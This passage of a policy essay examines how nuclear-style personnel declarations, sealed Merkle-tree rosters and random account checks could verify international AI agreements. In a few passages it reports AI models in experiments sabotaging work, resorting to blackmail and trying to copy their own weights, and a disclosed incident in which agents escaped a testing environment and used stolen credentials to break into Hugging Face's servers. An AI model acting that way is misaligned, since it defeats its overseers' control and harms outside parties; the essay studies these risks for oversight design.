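| Moved out to another post at Larkfield | −5 | −26 |
| Removed for cause | −1 | −2 |
| **On the roster on March 31** | **260** | **640** |
| Still waiting for a full check | 6 | 22 |
| Leavers now on another company's roster | 4 | 9 |
| Leavers in other known work | 2 | 13 |
| Leavers whose work is unknown | 1 | 3 |

The line for people still waiting for a check comes from the Department of Defense's annual PRP form. Unlike that form, this declaration also counts ordinary arrivals and departures, so anyone can verify the totals. The 254 people in critical posts plus 19 arrivals minus 13 departures make 260. The next declaration must start from 260. If it started from 251, Larkfield would have to account for the other nine people.

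To stop colleagues from guessing who was removed for cause, the authority could report such removals once a year for all five companies together.

Scher and colleagues propose unfiltered sharing with the United States and China, which would do much less damage here because the declaration contains no names.

### Why a fingerprint of a name is not enough

Counts alone are easy to invent. If inspectors arrived in June and asked who the 260 people counted in March were, Larkfield could make up a list of 260 names.

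Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, address the same problem for North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites, but the list could also serve as a set of targets. They proposed that North Korea hand over a short code that committed it to a complete list, then reveal the sites one by one as talks progressed. Larkfield could commit to a complete list of names in the same way and reveal them one by one.

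The code comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length, such as 256 bits. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint.

A fingerprint of a name alone would hide very little. A foreign intelligence service could take the names of the 70,000 or so people who attend the top AI conferences, compute all their fingerprints on a laptop in under a second and look for matches with the ones Larkfield had sent. Adding a job title and a start date wouldn't help much. Five possible titles and 2,000 possible dates would bring the total to 700 million combinations, which a laptop could test in less than 12 minutes at a million a second. As Philippe and colleagues explain, a hash function is sure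 to hide a text only if the text is a random choice from an enormous range of possibilities.

Larkfield therefore adds a salt, a long random number, to each entry before computing its fingerprint. A 256-bit salt has about 10^77 possible values, so even someone who guesses the right name can't confirm it. Each entry needs its own salt because opening an entry reveals its salt, and inspectors could use a shared one to test guesses about the rest of the roster.

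### Sealing the roster

If Larkfield computed one fingerprint for the whole roster, it could only open all of it or none of it. Philippe and colleagues solve this with a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For a roster of four people, where H is the hash function and r1 to r4 are the salts, the steps are:

```
h1 = H(r1, entry 1)     h2 = H(r2, entry 2)
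h3 = H(r3, entry 3)     h4 = H(r4, entry 4)

left  = H(h1, h2)
right = H(h3, h4)
root  = H(left, right)
```

Larkfield sends only the root to the international body. Months later, to open entry 3, it reveals that entry along with r3, h4 and "left". An inspector uses these to compute h3, then "right", then the root, and compares the result with the root Larkfield sent. The other three entries stay secret. A roster of 900 people fits into a tree with 1,024 places, and opening one entry takes ten extra fingerprints instead of two.

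If Larkfield added, removed or edited an entry after sending the root, the roster would no longer match it. The eCFR's rules for American reactors require companies to store electronic records so that nobody can alter them. But a foreign government would have to trust the company to do this, whereas it can check a root for itself.

Perry and Zhukov add several features that would suit a staff roster. Each new record for a warhead includes the fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can change an old record without breaking the chain. The United States and Russia don't trust each other's hash functions, so the system uses one from each country, and a forger would have to defeat both. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies proposed the system in 2021 and showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

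Their system also seals each part of a record separately, so a state could reveal where a warhead was and what work technicians did on it without naming them. Larkfield could likewise reveal only the category in each entry, which would let inspectors count 260 critical posts and 640 limited ones without seeing a name.

A seal proves that nobody has changed the list since it was sealed, but the list may have been false from the start. If Larkfield left 40 people out when it sealed the list in March, the seal won't reveal the omission, but Larkfield can't add them later when inspectors start asking about them.

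Philippe and colleagues go further by letting a state prove that a location was not in its declaration. They divide the map of North Korea into about 151,000 points and give each one its own place in the tree, whether or not it has a site. If the United States suspected a particular point, North Korea could open that point's place in the tree and show whether it had declared a site there.

Larkfield could similarly use passport numbers to assign everyone a place in a larger tree. Suppose a whistleblower reports in May that an engineer called Ilse Marten was training models at Larkfield in March. The company opens her place in the March tree. If her entry isn't there, that proves Larkfield didn't declare her.

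### Checking accounts at random

To find people missing from the roster, inspectors need to start from a different record. At Larkfield they can use the login accounts. The company has 1,000 accounts with covered access, meaning access that puts a person in the critical or limited category. There are more accounts than the 900 people on the roster because some people need two.

Suppose 20 of the accounts, or 2 percent, belong to people who are not on the roster, and Larkfield has disguised them as second accounts of declared employees. A computer comparing the accounts with the roster would find nothing wrong, so inspectors have to check who uses the accounts. They pick accounts at random after Larkfield has sealed that month's roster. For each one, the company opens the matching roster entry and brings the person in. The inspectors watch the person log in and ask about recent work in the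 account's records.

Each pick has a 98 percent chance of missing the undeclared people. The chance that 100 picks find at least one of them is:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

With 150 picks, the chance rises to about 95 percent. The real chances are slightly higher, at 88 and 96 percent, because inspectors would not pick the same account twice. At 20 minutes an account, two inspectors could check 100 accounts in a little over two days.

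This calculation assumes that the inspectors see the full set of accounts. They should take the accounts directly from the login system, because Larkfield could leave some off a list it prepared. They also need some assurance that the company has no second login system. A sample from the declared system can't include anyone who works on an undeclared project with its own logins, however many accounts the inspectors check.

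The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognize every false account they pick. If declared employees could deceive inspectors in half of these checks, the chance of finding a false account in a sample of 100 would fall to about 63 percent. Small groups are hard to detect even when no one deceives the inspectors. If Larkfield were hiding only two people, inspectors picking 100 accounts would find at least one of them about 19 percent of the time.

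If inspectors check 100 accounts and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of the accounts are false. At Larkfield, more than two dozen people could still be undeclared.

A single mismatch is weak evidence of cheating, because honest companies make mistakes too. If Larkfield had forgotten to close 10 accounts after people left, a sample of 100 would have about a 65 percent chance of including at least one of them. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification and then, if necessary, examining the suspicious area more intensively, for example by taking larger samples. If most of the next 300 accounts are in order and the exceptions all belong to people who have retired, Larkfield probably just forgot to close them.

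### What inspectors could do with the roster

The roster would help inspectors choose whom to interview. They could ask Larkfield to open the entries of two people who direct large training runs and three who recently left critical posts. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend holding such interviews in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety. They rate interviews as highly feasible and think states could be ready to conduct them within a year.

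Interviewees could also check the roster. Baker and colleagues describe a way for employees to look at their employer's declarations on a computer while representatives of both sides supervise without seeing the screen. An engineer could read the list for a 14-person team and tell the inspectors if a colleague is missing. The inspectors would not see the list, but they could use its fingerprint to confirm it was the one Larkfield had sealed.

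The declaration would also reveal unexplained departures. One departure with no known new job would be no cause for alarm, since people retire or travel. But if six of the 17 people who direct large training runs or grant access left in the same quarter, and the authority couldn't find out where any of them now worked, other states might suspect they had joined a secret project.

The authority would have to track people after they left, which the reactor register does not do. Scher and colleagues point to a more cooperative precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers employed in peaceful work. AI researchers might be more willing to stay in touch with an authority that helped them find jobs or paid them grants.

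Inspectors could also compare a company's staff with the computing it declares. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to use $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. The claim would look even more suspicious if the declaration listed the staff's scientific disciplines, as the biodefense forms do, and the company had no meteorologists. If Larkfield declared that it had stopped all large training runs, it should not be hiring people to direct them.

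A more precise comparison would use records from the data centers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would fingerprint and time-stamp all traffic between a data center and the outside world. The owner would later have to show that its declared work matched the traffic. Larkfield could also show which accounts had started each piece of work, and each account should belong to someone on that month's roster. Because the roster would already be sealed, the company couldn't change it afterwards to explain suspicious work.

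### What counts and names would cost

Once Larkfield has a monthly roster, a clerk could fill in the counts for the quarterly declaration in an afternoon, and few employees would have reason to object. But someone who saw only the counts couldn't choose anyone to interview. They also couldn't tell if Larkfield had moved 40 of its best researchers to a secret project and hired 40 beginners, provided the authority reported a plausible reason for each departure.

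Handing over the names would make both of these easier. Another government could look up the 260 people in critical posts, see what they had published and notice if the well-known ones disappeared. It could also compare lists from different countries to follow researchers who moved abroad.

The people listed would bear most of the burden. Foreign intelligence services could target them, and no one could take the names back after a leak. Some employees might turn down a critical post for that reason. The body that received the lists would also have to protect them as carefully as the companies protect their weights.

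Declaring counts and sealing the names avoids most of this, but inspectors who check 100 accounts at each visit would still see some names. If the accounts stayed the same, inspectors would have checked about 34 percent of them after four visits and 72 percent after 12, so quarterly inspections would reveal most of the roster within three years. Larkfield could slow this by identifying people to inspectors only by face and employee number, though an inspector might still recognize a prominent researcher.

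The seals cost almost nothing, and a company doesn't need to wait for a treaty to use them. Philippe and colleagues suggest that a state could commit to its list even before negotiations begin. Larkfield could seal its roster every month from now on and publish the root, which would reveal no names. If states reached an agreement in 2030, inspectors could ask to open entries from 2027, when the company had less reason to leave anyone out. These entries would give inspectors an older record to compare with the company's declaration, as UN inspectors in Iraq had when they checked the government's list of weapons experts.

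## Where the nuclear model fails for AI

A sealed roster would prevent Larkfield from later changing what it had declared, and random checks of login accounts could catch people the company had hidden inside its own systems. The most serious weakness of the nuclear model is that neither measure, nor even a better roster, would reveal a project that the government ran somewhere else.

### A secret project has no roster to inspect

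Suppose Larkfield's government recruits 60 engineers from universities and small companies, puts them in a building on a military base and keeps the project secret. Larkfield's roster would still be accurate. The base would have its own access list, which might be excellent, but inspectors would not know the list existed.

Nuclear inspectors can't see secret staff lists, but they can count material. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of how much material one weapon needs, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Critics mentioned in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) think a weapon could need two to eight times less, or 1 to 4 kilograms. Even if the threshold is wrong, stolen plutonium is missing from the store, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. An engineer who has worked out a better way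 to train models can also take the idea elsewhere in her head, and her employer will still have it.

The IAEA usually finds secret sites through tips rather than by counting material. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the agency unofficially learns of suspicious locations mainly from national intelligence agencies that volunteer information, and perhaps from whistleblowers. An AI inspectorate would need the same kind of help.

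Scher suggests paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposed a government's secret project would probably care more about leaving the country safely, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues note that this may take an extra agreement to ensure asylum law covers people persecuted for reporting on AI.

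Another of Scher's ideas is for investigators to pose as recruiters for a secret project and see who accepts. Even a few such operations might make researchers wary of real offers, because they couldn't tell the difference.

A roster becomes more useful once a tip arrives. If a whistleblower names ten colleagues at the base, inspectors can ask where each of them last appeared on a declared roster. The inspectors would then need access to the building. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state cannot refuse, but no member has ever requested one.

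### How far computer chips can replace plutonium

AI chips are the closest thing AI has to nuclear material. They are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and large clusters of them use a lot of electricity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how states could use infrared images of waste heat, energy-use records, and customs data on imported components to look for hidden data centers.

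Baker and colleagues propose that states declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would check that the declared uses are real and permitted, that nobody is using declared chips for something else, and that no large undeclared groups exist. A state that wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest check, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that this check works. If the weakest check were the one for undeclared chips, better staff lists would add little, because the staff of a hidden data center would not appear on them.

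Hardware checks work best against large training runs, but researchers can develop many new methods with much less computing capacity. Scher cites Peter Barnett's study of the innovations behind two AI models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Eight H100s fit in a single server, which uses about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few kitchen ovens. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that size, and the scheme by Baker and colleagues concerns thousands of chips.

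A small secret team would still have trouble learning whether its ideas worked. Many methods that work well in small experiments work less well in large ones, so the team would eventually want a big data center, and most of those would be under inspection. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the training code run on monitored chips and look for important new methods. Finding one would suggest that somebody had been doing research in secret. These reviews would not work against a state that had also hidden a large data center.

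Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA can use the same threshold for decades. The amount of computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as chips and training methods improve. Baker and colleagues think states probably can't prevent violations at any fixed level of computing forever. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models and gain time to prepare defenses. A staff declaration tied to a computing threshold would have the same problem, because more people who aren't on any list can train these models as training becomes cheaper.

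### Work outside the fence

Remote access is a smaller obstacle to using the nuclear model than it seems, because the reactor rules already cover people who could harm a plant electronically from somewhere else. An engineer in Lisbon can start a training run in Ohio from home, without passing a gate as everyone who enters a reactor must, but Larkfield could list her as easily as someone in the next room.

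The harder problem is that those rules apply only to licensed plants and companies applying for a license. Running a power reactor requires a license, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission knows every company that ought to have an access list. But anyone can study how to train an AI model without a license. A professor using eight chips may find a cheaper training method, and a volunteer working under a false name may improve a free program that every AI company uses. Neither would be on a roster, because no employer decided whether to give them access.

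A declaration that tried to include such people could become very long. Scher considers tens of thousands of relevant researchers a reasonable estimate, but counting all software engineers and everyone at AI chip companies would raise the number to tens of millions. Even the smaller group includes many people who work for organizations that have no roster.

Contractors do pass through access controls, but often another organization's. The outsiders who reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 used a contractor's access. A specialist quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) thought this had taken little more than a guess based on the pattern of Anthropic's web addresses. One group's success doesn't show that a government tried, so another expert went too far in telling Fortune (2026) that if a group from an online forum could get in, China already had. Even so, if Anthropic had declared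 the contractor's authorized staff that month, the list would have omitted some of the people using the model.

The best way to include these people is to require a list of users for each large group of chips. Baker and colleagues would require declarations from anyone who owns or uses such a group, including companies that rent chips out. The rental company could then act somewhat like a reactor licensee. If a university team rented 5,000 chips for a month, it would have to list everyone with a login for that month. Someone using eight chips in a basement would still not be covered. Baker and colleagues also warn that several small violations could add up to a large one, and suggest leaving a margin by setting the thresholds at perhaps half the level that worries the states.

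Open-source developers are hard to list, but their work is easy to see because they publish it. The IAEA collects and analyzes scientific papers for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and an AI inspectorate could do the same with papers and public code. Scher also expects many researchers to stop if states make some kinds of research illegal. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, an estimate the paper calls speculative. The people who continued would probably be the most determined, and those with government backing would not publish anything.

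### Work done by AI agents

Headcount is a useful measure of a company's capability only if people do most of the work. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Junior technical jobs have also made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring.

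Suppose the same ratio holds for Larkfield's 260 people in critical posts. If each works 40 hours a week, they work 10,400 hours in total and their agents work 62,400. If the ratio doubles over the next year and nobody joins or leaves, Larkfield will again declare 260 people, although total weekly hours will have risen from 72,800 to 135,200. This is only an illustration, because an agent's hour isn't worth the same as a researcher's and the Anthropic figure covers the whole company. Still, another state could read two identical declarations and miss a large increase in what Larkfield can do.

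Automation also makes secret projects easier to staff. Scher argues that most AI research requires both human experts and computing until AI systems are good enough to do it, and then requires only computing. By then, inspectors would learn more from a list of chips and copies of models than from a list of researchers.

That point may not have arrived. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention was now the main limit on what Anthropic's agents could produce. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. People still have to decide what the agents should do and judge whether they have done it. A declaration could therefore focus on the people who direct agents on frontier research. The list would be shorter and each name on it would matter more, but a government that wanted to cheat would also need to trust fewer people.

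Another answer is to put the agents on the roster. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition works equally well for an AI system. They propose comparing human and AI insiders on the same characteristics, such as how much access they have, how well they conceal their actions, and whether an outsider is directing them.

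*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the US government's insider rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", although the government now runs AI models on classified networks. The paper recommends testing a model for the particular job before giving it access, monitoring it continuously, and deciding in advance what behavior should end that access. The PRP treats missile crews in much the same way.

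In experiments, models have sabotaged work, resorted to blackmail and tried to copy their own weights. Pistillo and colleagues accept that models may not do this in ordinary use, because many of the experiments were designed to provoke it. But at least one serious incident has occurred outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). When an agent uses stolen credentials, access records may seem to show authorized staff at work, as with any stolen login.

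An agent's entry on Larkfield's roster could list the model version, what the agent may open, when its permission expires and which employee is responsible for it. Tests would have to replace background checks, since a model has no former employers or credit history. The two-person rule would also need to change, because two copies of one model probably have the same flaws. At least one of the pair should be a human or an unrelated model. Suspending an agent would be a much bigger decision than suspending a technician. If Larkfield found a fault in a model running as 5,000 agents, it might have to stop all of them at once, and managers would be tempted to wait for more evidence.

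States could then declare agent hours, or the computing that agents use, alongside staff numbers. Scher thinks close monitoring of AI systems would meet fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people. But AI systems are trivial to copy, and small models can run on ordinary consumer hardware, so a declaration of agents would again cover only the data centers that inspectors already knew about.

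### Loyalty to one state

The Defense Department has long expected allegiance of people with nuclear duties, and critical PRP posts require eligibility for Top Secret information, which is normally limited to US citizens. These requirements are reasonable for a missile crew, but a personnel declaration has to satisfy a rival, who will not feel safer knowing that Larkfield's engineers are loyal Americans.

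Screening for loyalty could make an agreement harder to verify. An engineer with relatives abroad or strong doubts about the government might be more willing than most to tell foreign inspectors about a violation. She is also more likely to fail the screening. A state that kept only its most loyal staff on sensitive projects would be better protected against spies but would leave inspectors with fewer potential whistleblowers.

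AI companies can't recruit the way missile units do, because most leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Just Security cites a survey in which 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. In June 2026, the government briefly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which cut off the company's own foreign employees from them overnight.

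A roster can also be a poor guide to who has the relevant skills, because qualified people may be left off it for their nationality. Under US rules on military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore expects that some companies may have to exclude them from tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model.

Lin Yue is an invented researcher from Chengdu who works at Larkfield. If the United States and China exchanged names under an AI agreement, both governments would receive hers, and the Chinese government could put pressure on her parents. Scher suggests that a researcher's country of origin might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by inspectors. Lin could then have to answer questions in front of a Chinese official, and her American employer might wonder what she had said. She would be safer with an observer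 from a neutral country.

Even the background checks could expose Lin. When a reactor company vets someone who has lived abroad and has little credit history in the United States, it must document its attempts to get financial information from the other country. A letter from Larkfield to a bank in Chengdu could reveal where she hoped to work.

States can avoid some of these conflicts by keeping vetting separate from declaring. Each government could judge loyalty in its own way and declare only what jobs people did. Loyalty can also include a duty to report wrongdoing. Scher cites a 1973 order in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report any activities outside the agency's legal charter. Leaders who signed an AI agreement could publicly order their officials and researchers to report violations. A government that planned to cheat could give the same order, so staff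 might wait to see what happened to the first person who obeyed it.

### What a stolen list would reveal

Organizations sometimes fail to protect their lists of sensitive staff. The hackers who broke into the US Office of Personnel Management, in the breach disclosed in 2015, took files from background checks and about 5.6 million people's fingerprints, which cannot be changed after a leak the way a password can.

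The Washington Post reported that autumn that the CIA had withdrawn officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution. The agency kept its own personnel files elsewhere, so the hackers had not stolen them. But the stolen files covered State Department employees, and anyone who had a list of embassy staff could look for people missing from those files. A rival that obtained Larkfield's roster could use it the same way. If a well-known engineer still had a Larkfield email address but no longer appeared in any category on the roster, she might be working on something secret.

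AI companies are also vulnerable. On October 26, 2026, a startup called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into some of Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was taking part in a program that lets outsiders test Anthropic's security. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, explains that the agents went through ordinary sales, personnel and IT software from other suppliers. By Cathedral's account, they reached salary and job offer details, meeting transcripts, and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

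Anthropic disputes how serious this was. It says the agents reached only a limited set of systems, and that its model weights, source code and customer conversations stayed out of reach. It also says its monitoring noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it tried the suppliers' (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

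Even if Anthropic is right on every point, outsiders got into a personnel system but did not get the weights. Companies naturally put their strongest defenses around the models. If Larkfield kept its roster with its other personnel records, the names of the people who could open the storage system would be much easier to steal than the files inside it. A competitor could use the names and salaries to make better offers. A spy might look for someone who had been refused a raise.

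Some people on an AI staff roster could be in physical danger. In 2007 the UN Security Council named two Iranian nuclear scientists, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi, in a sanctions resolution. Abbasi survived a bomb attack in 2010, attackers killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020, and Abbasi died in Israeli strikes in June 2025. The attackers probably learned little from the public list, since they must have had far better intelligence. But the attacks show that states sometimes kill the scientists they consider most important to a rival's program, and a declaration of critical AI staff would make it easier for them to choose targets.

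Baker and colleagues discuss a similar danger, that an enemy could use a declaration of data centers to choose targets. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk, and that states can deter attacks or protect the sites. This argument is fair for data centers but less convincing for researchers, who travel to conferences and go home at night.

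Each extra copy of the roster raises the risk that it leaks. Suppose each organization holding it has a 10 percent chance of a breach in a given year, and that the breaches are unrelated. The risk of a leak that year is then 10 percent if only Larkfield has the roster, 19 percent if the national authority also has a copy, and 27 percent if an international body has a third. These figures are invented, but the added risk is a good reason to keep the names at the company. Larkfield could also store the roster behind the same defenses as its model weights.

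### Blacklists and dissent

The organizations that run an access register can misuse it without having to steal it, as a spy would. When one reactor company denies someone access, the others must do the same until they have repeated the full checks. A welder who is denied access can still find work outside the nuclear industry, but a specialist in training frontier models may have only half a dozen possible employers. If they all consulted the same register, one unfair entry could end that specialist's career in the field.

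OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 shows how hard it would be for outsiders to judge such an entry. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it has not published the details.

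The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the break-in independently. He says the company told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to the press and said such abrupt dismissals discouraged other employees from speaking up.

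Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and may have good reasons not to say publicly what they did. But if AI companies shared refusals as reactor companies do, the register might have shown only that OpenAI had removed three people for mishandling sensitive information. Another employer could not have told whether they had been careless with secrets or had annoyed their managers. Such an entry could also hurt verification, because the people who deal with outside evaluators are among those inspectors would most want to meet.

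Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. A roster that required a manager to re-approve her access every month would probably have ended it on time. Expiry dates protect employees as well as secrets, because employees can't misuse access, or be accused of misusing it, after it expires.

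Governments have also used security clearances against critics, or at least given people reason to think so. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later opposed a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his clearance, citing defects of character and his associations with communists. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

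In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had called the 2020 election secure. The order also suspended the clearances of his colleagues at SentinelOne, a security company. The White House accused Krebs of abusing his office to censor conservative opinions, while critics called the order retaliation. If AI staff needed government clearance to do their jobs, a similar order could stop much of a company's work.

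Appeals are the usual protection, but they can be narrow. Thomas Egan lost his job as a laborer at a base for nuclear-armed submarines because the Navy refused him a clearance. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not decide whether the refusal was justified. A 2012 presidential directive forbids officials to use clearances to punish whistleblowers and lets employees ask inspectors general to review their cases. An AI register should offer a hearing before an independent judge, as the Energy Department's program does, and companies should share a refusal only after the employee has had a chance to challenge it.

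Counts also let inspectors look for a pattern without knowing the details of any case. Suppose that 60 of the 900 people on Larkfield's roster have spoken to inspectors, and that the company removes six people for cause in a year, four of whom are among those 60. If the removals had nothing to do with the conversations, the chance of four or more such cases would be less than one in 3,000. There might still be an innocent explanation, since people already in dispute with their employer may be more likely to contact an inspector. But an independent reviewer would have good reason to examine those four files first.
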